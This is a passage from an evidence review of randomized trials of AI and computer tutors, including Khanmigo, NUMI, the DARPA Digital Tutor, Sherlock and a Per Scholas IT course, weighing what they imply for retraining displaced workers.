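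Records from a maths learning platform cover a longer period but are weaker evidence about causes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares problems that students could easily give to AI with problems that they could not. After ChatGPT's release, students' results on the first kind, relative to the second, got worse on supervised tests but better on unsupervised ones, where the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. Students probably did better on the unsupervised tests because they used AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI also used it. A retraining course that tests people at home could therefore report rising scores while its students were learning less.

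## Which AI tutors have improved learning, and which have not?

The largest randomized trials of tutors built on language models have taken place in schools and universities, with students rather than displaced workers. But the trials include thousands of people, which makes small effects easier to detect, and some lasted long enough to record whether learners kept using the tutor once it was no longer new. Results from four of them range from a gain of 0.15 standard deviations to a loss of 0.37.

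### A tutor that pupils rarely asked

Khan Academy, an education nonprofit with a website of lessons and exercises, launched its AI tutor Khanmigo in 2023. Khanmigo appears in a chat window beside each exercise and offers hints and questions, but not answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who had fallen behind in maths already attended daily small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other year groups continued their usual sessions with teachers, worksheets and, in 14 schools, practice software without an AI tutor.

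Pupils in the chosen year groups gained about 0.06 standard deviations (SD) more per school year than the others, and about 0.08 SD more in the second year, when they practised more. Either gain is less than one point on an exam with an SD of 10 points. But the licence costs about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring, which raises scores more, costs several thousand dollars.

Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers a larger figure from the same paper, 0.14 SD, which is the effect of taking part in the programme rather than of being offered it. Pupils left the sessions once they had caught up, so in the second year those in the chosen year groups were in the programme for only about 60% of the time. Dividing the effect of being offered the programme, 0.084 SD, by 0.6 gives 0.14. This assumes that pupils stopped benefiting as soon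 as they left, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some of the benefit.

Both figures are for the whole programme, and Oreopoulos and Low doubt that the chatbot contributed much. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average, and 0.009 in classrooms where pupils mastered new skills most efficiently. The 0.007 estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from either, so the AI may have added a little or nothing.

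Pupils also made little use of Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% messaged it at least once, but the typical pupil sent nothing on two-thirds of practice days and messaged it in only 17% of exercise sessions where they had made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only one in seven contained a maths question or a step of reasoning.

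Among pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more on the tests. After the researchers adjusted for skills mastered, pupils who chatted more did no better than those who chatted less. Pupils chose how much to chat, so this is only weak evidence about what caused the gains, but it fits the view that the exercises caused most of them. Khan Academy matched those exercises to each pupil's test scores, and some of the control sessions may have matched work to pupils less well.

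In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor's chat window open automatically, but students sent no more messages than before. Its leaders have since called the tutor "a non-event" for most students and redesigned it to interact with them throughout practice.

### Help that arrives after a mistake

A second trial in the same district did separate the effect of the AI from that of the exercises. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built a maths practice website called NUMI for the study, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. More than 6,000 pupils in 20 schools used it for one lesson of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and took a four-question test in class about a week later.

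The website randomly assigned pupils to work with or without an AI tutor called NUMI. Pupils without NUMI saw a worked solution after a wrong answer. Pupils with NUMI were automatically taken through the problem in steps after their first mistake, and later mistakes alternated between this and the worked solution. They could also ask for help getting started, and NUMI would give them a choice between the right first step and a common misconception.

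The website also randomly assigned some pupils in each group to a mastery rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The rest could move on when they liked. Oreopoulos and colleagues expected the rule to make the AI more useful, because a pupil who has to solve the next question alone has a reason to understand the last one.

Among pupils without AI, the mastery rule increased practice but did not improve scores on the test a week later. It led pupils to complete 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row right by 29 percentage points. The lack of improvement on the test is surprising, because in the studies Bloom relied on, mastery learning raised scores a great deal even without tutors. But three correct answers in a row is a crude measure of mastery. A pupil who keeps trying similar questions may eventually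 get three right by luck or by copying the pattern, and may forget it by the following week.

Under the mastery rule, pupils with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, and they needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer. But they took almost three minutes longer, which left them less time for the second exercise and makes results on that material hard to interpret.

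On the test question about the first exercise, 40.2% of mastery pupils with AI answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without. If the AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100. But the gap is similar in size to the benefit of practising the topic at all, about 4 percentage points.

In their analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), the researchers had chosen a different main measure, which was how much better each pupil did on the topic they had practised than on one they had not. By that measure, the AI had almost no effect without the mastery rule, and adding the rule increased the effect by only about 0.04 of a question, which could easily be chance. NUMI's best result is promising, but it comes from one test question after a single lesson.

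### A course chatbot that most students never opened

At the University of Maryland, students with access to an AI tutor got lower grades than those without it. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, that answered questions from materials the instructor had selected. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the university's provost wanted a trial before giving the chatbot to all 40,000 students. The trial took place in autumn 2025 with 30 instructors and their 2,379 students. The researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add the chatbot to their courses.

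Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in classes with the chatbot than in classes taking the same course without it. Participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments was 0.90 SD lower. Across all the courses in the trial, including those with only a similar course for comparison, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but the evidence was weaker. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to college.

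Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that the trial hardly tested tutoring. Only about 15% of students with access used the chatbot, and about 40% of those used it in just one session. It gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students instead at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues found that almost three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while fewer than 1% were for feedback on a student's own work.

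If the chatbot had harmed only the students who used it, the average harm to them would have been about 2.5 SD (the 0.37 SD effect of offering it, divided by take-up of 0.15). That is larger than the gain Bloom claimed for a personal tutor, and it is implausible for a tool that many of its users opened once. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also reports that the results held even for students who had access to the chatbot but did not use it.

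So either something else about those classes changed, or the two groups of instructors differed from the start. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could noticeably affect the results, and instructors who set fewer quizzes also give students fewer chances to participate. Instructors with the chatbot may also have expected it to answer routine questions and given less help themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have displaced other learning activities. Students who used it were more likely than classmates who didn't to say they asked their instructors fewer questions, but such displacement could affect only a small part of each class. The trial gives colleges no reason to expect that simply switching on a chatbot will raise grades, but it is only weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers them.

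### Choosing the next problem

The clearest gain came from Taipei, where adaptively choosing each pupil's next programming problem raised scores on an unassisted exam by 0.15 SD. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* explains that all 1,047 pupils had the same lessons and the same chatbot, so the experiment did not test the effect of the chatbot itself. Barshay (2026) notes in *The quest to build a better AI tutor* that the chatbot had instructions not to give away answers. Half of the pupils, chosen at random, got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard within each module. For the other half, the software adjusted the difficulty based on how each pupil was doing and what they discussed with the chatbot.

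The chatbot conversations were evidence of what a pupil knew. A pupil who solves a loop exercise after asking what a loop is probably needs another easy one, while a pupil who solves it without help can skip ahead. A program that records only right and wrong answers would treat both pupils the same.

According to The Hechinger Report, pupils new to Python gained more from the adaptive order than those with some experience, who did just as well with the fixed order. The researchers think the adaptive order worked by keeping pupils more engaged in practice. Pupils in both groups had volunteered for the course, so they were probably keener than average.

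The Hechinger Report also repeats a claim that the gain was equivalent to 6 to 9 months of extra schooling, from a five-month course. Conversions like this are unreliable. Barshay reports that the research organization Accelerate equated a difference of 0.11 SD, linked to a maths tutor called Goblins, with about three months of learning. At that rate, a gain of 0.15 SD would equal about four months. The result depends on which pupils' normal yearly progress is used for comparison, a choice that standard deviations at least avoid.

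### Which features made the difference?

| Tutor | What the researchers randomized | How it treats answers | When people used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | The whole programme, by year group | Withholds them | In compulsory sessions, but chatting was optional | Up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| NUMI | The AI and the mastery rule, separately | Guides pupils in steps | In one lesson, with automatic help after mistakes | Up 3 points on one question, possibly by chance |
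| Maryland chatbot | Access, by instructor | Gives them by default | Whenever students chose | Grades down 0.37 SD |
| Taipei tutor | The order of problems | Withholds them | In a voluntary course | Up 0.15 SD |

The tutors in the three trials with positive results all avoid giving direct answers, while the Maryland chatbot usually gave them. None of these trials varied that feature, so we can't tell whether it explains the results. The closest test is the Turkish school experiment, in which safeguards prevented harm, but the safer chatbot was also more accurate. Withholding answers may also make students lose interest, which Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest may have happened in the Turkish experiment once students realized that the tutor would not solve the problems for them.

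Mastery is the feature with direct evidence, but that evidence is less encouraging than older research on tutoring would suggest. NUMI's mastery rule did not improve memory by itself, and the result that supports combining it with AI could be due to chance. Khan Academy's exercises also required mastery, but every pupil in the programme had them, so that trial cannot isolate their effect.

Scheduling is a more persuasive explanation for how much people practise. Pupils in the Tennessee sessions averaged about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, whereas the median American user logs only a few hours a year, as Oreopoulos and Low note. They cite a trial in Ghana where two scheduled school sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. With Goblins, teachers assigned the problems and half of 6,000 middle-school pupils solved at least two a week,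 but only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

Getting people to use a tutor does not guarantee that they learn more. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial of a literacy platform in which encouragement from human tutors raised pupils' use of the platform but not their achievement. The Tennessee pupils avoided talking to the AI even though their practice was scheduled. NUMI addressed this problem by starting the conversation itself after a mistake, but pupils used it for only one lesson, and they might learn to click through such help if they saw it every day.

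The trials also differ in what the tutor replaced. Schools used Khanmigo in time they already gave to remedial maths, and pupils attended just as often as before, so its small gain is relative to other teaching. NUMI's AI took time that pupils would have spent on further questions. In Taipei, both groups took the same new course, and the tutor replaced nothing. We can only guess whether the Maryland chatbot reduced contact with instructors. A trial could directly test the effect of replacing teaching by giving some classes a tutor on top of their usual hours and others a tutor in place of some of those hours.

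### What carries over to adults

A laid-off support agent studying in the evening has no timetable and no teacher to start the session. In that respect, the agent is more like the Maryland students than the Tennessee pupils. Having lost a job, the agent might be more motivated to use a tutor than a 12-year-old in remedial maths. But about 85% of the Maryland students with access never tried the chatbot, even though they had grades at stake. Some may have preferred ChatGPT or another tool they already knew, and a displaced worker could do the same.

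Keeping adult learners engaged is also a challenge, according to Reddig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who tested an intelligent tutoring system in nine algebra classes at a technical college. They compared three versions of the tutor. One showed every small step of each problem, another removed steps as the learner's estimated mastery rose, and a third showed steps only on demand. Because all three groups used a tutor, the experiment compares designs for adults but doesn't test whether a tutor beats an ordinary class.

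Large online programming courses are closer to what the agent might take, since people join them by choice and can leave at any time. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite research by Nie and others (2024) on such courses as a warning that AI may reduce engagement with course materials or change where students put their effort. Reduced engagement matters more in a voluntary course than in a school, where pupils have to keep attending even if they lose interest.

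The Taipei result may be the most useful for retraining. Its lessons came from an online course on Coursera, a commercial course website, that had enrolled more than 44,000 people, and its pupils took part voluntarily outside school hours. Beginners gained the most, and a customer support worker retraining in networking would be a beginner. Beginners in the Texas experiment seemed not to know what to ask ChatGPT, but they would not have to decide that with a program that chooses the next problem for them. Such a program could also suit adults returning to study after a long gap, who may remember how to divide binary numbers but not what a subnet is, although the Taipei experiment tested teenagers and so does not show how well it would work for these adults.

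Software can also contact learners first. In *Let's Chat* (2026), a chatbot without generative AI messaged students in large undergraduate courses, which raised their final grades and their use of support such as tutoring. A tired parent may benefit more from a reminder that one router exercise is left than from a better explanation they never open.

The Tennessee figures give a rough idea of how much time might be needed. At 0.007 SD per hour, six hours a week for ten weeks would raise the agent's score by about 0.4 SD, or 4 points on a certification exam with an SD of 10. This assumes that the agent learns as much in the sixtieth hour as in the first, that adults learn networking as quickly as children learn maths, and that the agent puts in all 60 hours. The Tennessee pupils averaged about 11 hours in the whole second year, even with a scheduled session every day and a teacher in the room.

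## Has computer tutoring ever replaced years of job experience?

Two computer tutors, both older than large language models, produced much larger gains than the school programmes. The US military paid for them, and their learners were adults training for a job. Sherlock taught Air Force technicians to trace faults in the equipment they used to test F-15 electronics, and the Digital Tutor taught new Navy sailors to run and repair computer networks. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) reports that 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved technicians' performance on hard, rare faults about as much as four years on the job did. It also reports that sailors who spent 16 weeks with the Digital Tutor outscored technicians with more than nine years' service.

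### Rare faults in an F-15 repair shop

When an electronic unit on an F-15 seems to fail, the ground crew sends it to a repair shop. Technicians there connect it to a test station, a large machine that imitates the aircraft's signals and measures how the unit responds. Sometimes the fault is in the station instead. Gott (1995) explains in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* that technicians can see very little of what the station is doing and need eight to ten years to become expert at repairing it.

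Trainees learn slowly partly because the stations seldom break. Faults also occur at random, so a trainee can't start with easy ones and work up to hard ones. Parker writes in *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* that the shop usually gave hard faults to its most experienced people, because keeping planes flying came first and nobody wanted a novice to damage expensive equipment. A trainee could therefore spend years in the shop and rarely attempt the repairs that distinguish an expert.

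The Air Force had already tried something like an AI assistant, giving technicians step-by-step repair guides and machines that diagnosed their own faults. Parker points out that no designer could anticipate every fault, and warns that these aids gave technicians a false sense of security and kept them from developing the expertise they needed to fix the faults the aids didn't cover.

Sherlock instead gave trainees 34 faults to find on a simulated test station. They could take measurements, swap parts and ask for hints at five levels of detail. The first version gave everyone the same problems in the same order, so the adaptive choice of problems that helped the Taipei pupils can't explain its results. A second version added a review after each problem, which showed the trainee's steps beside an expert's.

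### What the Sherlock trials compared

In the first trial, researchers paired 32 airmen with similar skill scores and randomly chose one of each pair to use Sherlock. These airmen spent about 20 hours on it over three weeks, while the others continued their usual on-the-job training. Everyone then talked through how they would trace a fault, and the examiners did not know who had used the tutor. The Sherlock group scored about 20 points higher than the others, and its average was close to that of skilled airmen with nine and a half years' experience. Five to six months later, it was still about 15 points ahead.

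*The Besieged Workplace* (Gott, 1996) summarizes the second trial, which randomly assigned 41 airmen either to use the tutor or to work with senior team leaders in the shop. The tutored group used it for one and a half to two hours a day over about seven days, or roughly 10 to 14 hours, and the other group spent the same hours in the shop. The trial is unusually useful here because it compares tutoring with the same amount of ordinary job experience. The table also shows the scores of 13 master technicians, who averaged more than ten years in the job.

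| Test afterwards | Job training only | Sherlock | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First spoken test | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Second spoken test | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Written test | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Spoken test, unfamiliar equipment | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Written test, unfamiliar equipment | 72 | 80 | 88 |

The first two groups differed by 0.76 to 1.27 standard deviations, more than the median of 0.66 for intelligent tutoring systems. On the equipment that Sherlock taught, its users matched or beat the masters. On equipment that nobody had seen before, they closed between half and three-quarters of the gap between the other trainees and the masters. This is better evidence of transfer than most tutoring studies provide.

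Scores on the first spoken test had a standard deviation of 37 points among airmen who had only job training, but just 5 points among those who used Sherlock. Some trainees were evidently learning well in the shop already, and Sherlock probably helped the others most. Sherlock users also replaced parts far less often. Gott describes replacing parts as what technicians do when they have run out of ideas.

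Both trials compared the test scores of tutored airmen with those of other airmen who had served more than seven years longer. Neither trial followed anyone through four years of work, so "four years" is best read as a rough conversion of test scores into time. The tests covered one kind of fault-finding, which airmen got little practice at in the shop, and a master with ten years' service presumably knows many things the tests left out. No one in these tests had to repair a real station.

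The trainees also had experience already, averaging 28 months in the first trial's Sherlock group and 33 months in the second trial. Sherlock may have replaced some of the years it takes a competent worker to become an expert, but its users had already spent more than two years becoming competent. Such tutoring would suit a technician who has worked on an IT desk for a couple of years but has never seen a major network failure. The trials are weaker evidence that it would help a support agent who has yet to get the job.

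### Copying 24 human tutors

The Digital Tutor started with beginners. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, chose Navy IT as its subject because ships depended on networks that their crews often could not fix. About 2,000 sailors a year trained for this work, yet ships referred some 5,000 faults a year to civilian experts on shore. Technicians themselves had caused about a fifth of all reported faults.

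The project team first looked for recognized experts in subjects such as routers and operating systems, and tried them out in half-hour lessons with a single student, because a good lecturer can be a poor tutor. The 24 who passed taught 15 sailors, mostly one-to-one, for nearly all of a 16-week course. The team recorded every session. For each topic, one of the tutors usually worked with a software engineer to turn the recordings into a program, which the team tested on sailors and revised. Finding the tutors and running the human-taught course used about half the project's funding. Acuitus, the company that built the system, writes in its *Veterans Survey* that developing the full course took three years.

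Sailors worked on real Navy software while the program tracked their actions. It explained a concept, then gave them a fault to fix using that concept. It asked them to justify their steps, even correct ones, and rarely gave an answer or a direct hint. Everyone spent about a week on each topic, and those who learned quickly got harder problems instead of finishing early. The course therefore aimed to teach far more in the usual time.

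The digital tutor also needed staff. Sailors spent about six hours a day with the tutor and two in a study hall, where a Navy instructor led a group of about five. An IT expert often came to the last session of the week to explain the hardest material. The tutor could also call for human help when it could not handle a learner's difficulty. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012) states that none of the training it assessed was purely computer-based.

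### Sixteen weeks against nine years

In spring 2012 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that had not built the tutor, compared 12 of the tutor's graduates with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians who averaged 9.6 years in the fleet. The technicians' commands had picked them as especially capable. In the main test, teams of three spent two and a half days finding faults in working copies of Navy systems. Evaluators planted these faults, which they took from a database of about 20,000 that ships' crews had been unable to fix.

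| Test | Digital Tutor | Classroom course | Fleet technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
| Share of those solved | 74% | 38% | 52% |
| Written test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Interview, out of 5 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
| Designing a network, out of 5 | 3.89 | 1.71 | 2.73 |
| Finding and fixing security problems | 44% | 45% | 69% |

Only the tutor teams attempted the hardest faults, and they solved three out of five. Morrison and Fletcher also report that the tutor teams caused new damage in 14% of their attempts, compared with 41% for the fleet technicians and 33% for the classroom graduates. Each group had only two teams in the network design test, so the differences there could easily be due to chance.

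The tutor group did not come first in security. The expert who was to teach the subject was called away shortly after the human-taught course began, and the replacements were less skilled at both security and tutoring. So that course, and the software based on it, relied largely on lectures. The tutor's graduates did about as well as the classroom group and worse than the fleet technicians, although with four teams in each group, the gap between the tutor and fleet teams could be due to chance. Fletcher and Morrison take this as a sign of how much the tutor depended on the people it was modeled on.

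The size of the advantage in fault-finding depends on how it is calculated. In 2014 Fletcher and Morrison put the tutor teams 4.19 SD ahead of the fleet technicians, more than twice what Bloom claimed for a personal tutor. In 2012 they had put the same result at 0.85 SD. The smaller figure matches the gap in average points per problem (3.78 against 2.00, out of 5) divided by the spread of scores on single problems. The larger one is the gap between the teams' total scores divided by the spread of those totals, which is much narrower because good and bad luck largely cancel out over dozens of problems. Neither figure measures how far ahead an average sailor would be when working alone, which is the kind of advantage most other tutoring studies report.

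The experienced technicians may also have been a poor benchmark. On average, they scored lower on the written test and in the interview than people fresh from a classroom. Fletcher and Morrison half expected this, because technicians on large ships often specialize and their refresher training varies. If nine years of service do not raise someone's score on a test, a high score is poor evidence that a trainee has gained the equivalent of nine years' experience. The fault-finding results are stronger evidence, because teams of experienced technicians beat the classroom-trained teams, and the tutor-trained teams did much better than both.

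The sailors were not randomly assigned to courses. The tutor graduates came from two classes of 20 and may not have been typical of their classmates. Selection probably did not put the classroom group at a disadvantage, because its members were the first 12 of 30 to pass a certification exam and scored slightly higher than the tutor group on the military's entrance test. But the tutor course covered IT principles in more depth than the others, so some of its graduates' lead may come from the material rather than the tutoring.

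The interviews are the best check on these doubts. Each panel questioned people one at a time and did not know which of the new sailors had used the tutor. The panels rated the tutor graduates about 0.9 standard deviations above the classroom group, a large difference given that the tutor graduates had trained for less than half as long. However, the average tutor graduate scored just over 2.5, on a scale where 5 meant knowing as much as the panel did.

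### What supervisors thought

The Navy later adopted the Digital Tutor for 18 weeks of a 27-week course, which it ran alongside the traditional 37-week course. *An Analysis of Personalized Learning Systems for Navy Training and Education Settings* (Robbins, 2016) describes a Navy survey of 58 recent graduates of the tutor course, 59 of the traditional course, and their supervisors. Respondents reported how well the graduates performed 33 important tasks at work.

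Supervisors gave tutor graduates an average rating of 2.9 and traditional graduates 3.3. They considered the traditional graduates better at four tasks and saw no clear difference in the other 29. Tutor graduates rated themselves 3.6, and traditional graduates rated themselves 3.4. The Navy concluded that the Digital Tutor was "at best" as effective as the course it was meant to improve on.

Supervisors knew which course each sailor had taken, and some may have distrusted the new one. The survey also collected opinions rather than records of faults fixed. Even so, supervisors should have noticed if new sailors could outperform people with nine years' service. Perhaps the ships, like the F-15 shop, kept the hard problems for senior staff, so the new sailors seldom had a chance to show their extra skill. Roughly equal performance after ten fewer weeks of training would still be a considerable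 saving of time.

By the Navy's figures, the tutor course cost about $88,000 per student and the traditional course $56,000. These figures leave out the value of having each sailor in the fleet ten weeks sooner. To cover the extra $32,000, those weeks would have to be worth $3,200 each, which seems a lot for a junior technician. Fletcher and Morrison, however, cite an estimate that the traditional course costs about $180,000 more per person than the tutor. That estimate assumes that graduates of the traditional course would need seven years of training on the job to catch up, and Robbins objects that there is no accepted way to convert test scores into years of training.

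### A hundred veterans

The nearest thing to retraining displaced workers was a programme for military veterans. Fletcher (2017) reports in *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* that 97 of 100 veterans completed an 18-week civilian version of the course. The 86 who looked for jobs started on an average of $73,000 a year, about what IT technicians with three to five years' experience earned. Fletcher and Morrison report that all but one of those who sought IT work found it within six months.

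In some ways these people were like the support agent. Nearly half had no education beyond high school, and few had IT training. They had left the military about five years earlier, and only 28% had a job when they joined. But they were 30 on average, younger than many displaced workers.

The programme had no control group, so nobody knows how many of these people would have found similar work without it. People who can give 18 weeks to a full-time course are probably better organized than most unemployed people and able to cover their rent during that time. A programme with only 100 places may also be able to choose promising applicants and help them with interviews. A lottery among suitable applicants, like the one in a later trial of civilian IT training, would have shown the whole programme's effect, though not how much of it was due to the software.

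The $73,000 average also leaves out the three people who dropped out and the 11 who finished but did not look for a job. If all 14 had earned nothing, the average for everyone who started would be about $63,000. That is still high for a group in which most people had been out of work. The course probably helped many of them, but we don't know how much, or how much of that help came from the tutor.

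Few displaced workers could study as the sailors did, with full-time pay, compulsory attendance, and an instructor in the room. If the veterans kept the sailors' eight-hour day, their course took about 720 hours. The support agent, with six free hours a week, would need 120 weeks, or well over two years, to study for that long. Most of the University of Maryland students never opened their chatbot, so the timetable and the people around the learners probably explain much of the 97% completion rate.

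### Why so few copies?

Despite these results, few imitations followed, and Fletcher and Morrison give several reasons. Whoever builds such a tutor has to pay for it in advance, and the benefits come slowly and often go to somebody else. DARPA paid for this one from a research budget, while any savings would go to the fleet. Expert programmers also had to write nearly all of it, so a teacher who knew the subject could not simply add a lesson. The builders of Sherlock had met the same problem, even though their tutor covered only one job on one aircraft. Lajoie, Eggan and Lesgold (1988), in *Instructional Strategies for a Coached Practice Environment*, call it "a massive undertaking".

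IT also changes quickly. The systems in the 2012 assessment ran Windows XP, and a course that depends on recordings of experts and hand-written software is expensive to keep up to date. The Navy's survey then weakened the case for paying, and Robbins wrote in 2016 that the survey threatened the programme's existence.

Some of the people who built the Digital Tutor have moved to a different market. According to Matuschak's *DARPA Digital Tutor*, the engineer who describes himself as largely responsible for the tutor has founded a company with former colleagues that seems to focus on early maths. Another maths product for children advertises a link to the DARPA work, but Matuschak sees little sign that it models what learners know in detail, as the original did.

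The Navy also paid for a cheaper tutor for the same kind of trainee. *ITADS*, by Ramachandran, Jensen and colleagues, describes a system that took 26 months to build. It gives new sailors a virtual copy of a ship's network with a fault in it and a list of possible causes, which they cross off or confirm as they test. The program checks each decision against the evidence they have uncovered so far, so it can detect when a trainee has ruled something out too early without holding a conversation, which the designers had rejected as too expensive. Navy staff can write and edit the problems themselves.

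In a small trial, ten sailors practised with ITADS on ten days spread over nine weeks, while five others had half a day to learn the software and half a day to review the lessons. Both groups then worked on six faults without hints. The ITADS group fully diagnosed and fixed 62% of the faults, compared with 38% for the others, and took an average of 18 minutes less per exercise. Its scores were 19% higher, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

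Since the test took place inside ITADS, part of the gain in speed may just be familiarity with the program. The comparison group also got no other practice in place of the ten days on ITADS. The trial therefore suggests that practising on realistic faults helps, but it does not show that ITADS teaches more than ten days with an instructor and a broken network would. Ramachandran and colleagues did not test anyone aboard a ship, and they left how long the skills last to later studies.

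Language models remove one constraint on these projects by making conversation and new practice problems cheap to produce. DARPA (2024) has returned to the subject with a competition for AI tutors for adults, prompted by skill shortages in fields such as cybersecurity and data. A displaced support agent could already ask a language model for a hundred network faults and an explanation of each. Sherlock and the Digital Tutor also gave their users equipment to test, faults chosen by experts, and paid time to practise, none of which a chatbot provides by itself.

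## What happened when a job-training programme added an AI tutor?

The military paid people to learn from Sherlock and the Digital Tutor. Per Scholas tried something much smaller with civilians, most of whom had no job while they studied. Working with the American Institutes for Research (AIR), it added an intelligent tutoring system to a free IT course and tested it in a randomized trial with 2,543 learners in 134 cohorts. According to AIR's *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%*, learners with access to the tutor were 25% more likely to earn their certificate within a month of the course ending. Access had no effect on how many people finished the course or earned further certificates.

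### The course and its hardest questions

The course, IT Support, lasts 12 weeks and prepares people for CompTIA A+, the standard entry certificate for IT support work. Learners must pass two exams, and Per Scholas pays the fees. About half of its learners have no qualification beyond high school, and roughly a third have a job while they study. The support agent would fit in well, though the course would be hard to fit into six free hours a week.

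Each exam includes five or six practical questions that describe a situation and require knowledge from several lessons. Per Scholas told Cade and colleagues that these questions were among the biggest obstacles to passing. Learners had few good practice questions with explanations of why each answer was right or wrong, so when they got stuck they either asked an instructor or went without help.

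The University of Memphis built the tutor, which gave learners more of this practice. Its screens imitated the layout of the real exam, and learners could open their course notes during a problem. After the three trial scenarios, the team planned about 12 more. Completing all 15 once would take four or five hours, at 15 to 20 minutes each. Cade and colleagues estimated the cost at about $0.90 per scenario for each user, or $13.50 for all 15.

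The tutor was added to the course and replaced none of it. AIR had planned to introduce it in some course sections and not others, so whole cohorts, averaging 19 people, were probably assigned by lottery. Learners in the comparison cohorts still had instructors, labs, a textbook and whatever they found online, so the tutor had to improve on a course that was already good. Earlier randomized trials had found that Per Scholas raises its learners' earnings.

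### How big is a 25% increase?

The 25% is a relative increase, and AIR does not report the certification rates it is based on. The table shows what a 25% increase would mean at several hypothetical rates.

| Certified within a month without the tutor | Certified within a month with access | Extra certificates per 100 learners |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37.5% | 7.5 |
| 44% | 55% | 11 |
| 60% | 75% | 15 |
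| 76% | 95% | 19 |

The comparison group's certification rate must have been below 80%, since a 25% increase on 80% would be 100%. AIR's *Boosting Readiness for Tech Careers with Intelligent Tutoring* gives 80% as Per Scholas's usual certification rate. The usual rate is higher, possibly because it includes people who pass more than a month after the course or leaves out those who drop out.

Researchers also sometimes write "25% more likely" when they mean that the odds rose by 25%. If 44% of the comparison group passed, 25% higher odds would bring the pass rate to about 50%, while a 25% increase in the rate itself would bring it to 55%. The title of AIR's summary refers to certification rates, so the 25% is probably an increase in the rate.

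AIR gives no margin of error either. People in a cohort share an instructor and a timetable and tend to do well or badly together, so 2,543 learners in 134 cohorts provide less information than 2,543 people assigned one by one. If half of the learners had access and a tenth of the variation in results was between cohorts, the trial would be about as precise as one with 900 individually assigned people, and a gap of more than 6 or 7 percentage points would arise by chance only about one time in 20. Under those assumptions, a gain of 11 points would be convincing but a gain of 5 would not. Still, a few unusual instructors would affect this trial much less than the Maryland one, which had only 30.

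AIR helped design the tutor it then evaluated, and paid for the work from its own fund. The lottery limits how much AIR's involvement could bias the result, but that involvement is another reason to want the full figures.

### From everyone offered the tutor to those who used it

Nearly half of the learners with access never opened the tutor. The rest used it six times on average, for about 22 minutes at a time, or 2.2 hours over the whole course. That is enough time to work through roughly half of the planned scenarios once.

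The 25% is the effect of being offered the tutor, and the effect of using it was probably larger. In this hypothetical example, each group has 100 learners, 55 of whom would use the tutor if offered it.

| | Certified among the 55 who would use it | Certified among the 45 who would not | Certified among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without access | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| With access | 37 | 18 | 55 |

Access raises the overall certificate rate by 11 percentage points, from 44% to 55%, a 25% increase. All 11 extra certificates go to the 55 users, whose rate rises by 20 points, from 47% to 67%. Dividing the 11 points by the take-up of 0.55 also gives 20 points. This method doesn't work for the relative increase, since 25% divided by 0.55 is 45%, while the users' relative gain is 42%.

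Comparing users with non-users would overstate the tutor's effect. In the example, 67% of users and 40% of non-users pass, but 7 points of that gap arise because the users were more likely to pass even without the tutor. Samia Amin of AIR and Tamara Johnson of Per Scholas wrote in Work Shift that learners who used the tutor were more likely to pass. That may well be true, but the lottery supports the claim about access to the tutor, and a claim about use needs an extra assumption.

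The assumption that access made no difference to people who never opened the tutor could easily be wrong. Managers at Per Scholas hoped the tutor would reduce how many questions learners asked after hours, which would give instructors more time for everyone else. Users may also have explained a scenario to a classmate. If two of the 11 extra certificates in the example went to non-users for either reason, the users' gain would fall from 20 points to about 16.

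### Learning, exam practice or an earlier exam

A certificate is a better measure than most tutoring studies use. The exam tests what learners can do without the tutor, and neither AIR nor the University of Memphis wrote it. Earlier intelligent tutoring systems raised scores much less on standardized tests than on tests that matched their lessons, but here the developers deliberately copied the style of the standardized test.

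People could have earned certificates sooner because they understood IT better, because they were better at answering exam questions, or because they took the exam earlier. The tutor's design could have produced any of these effects. Learners and instructors had said that test anxiety and low confidence were problems, and the team wanted people to feel comfortable going into the exam. Someone who has already seen similar screens several times may book the exam sooner.

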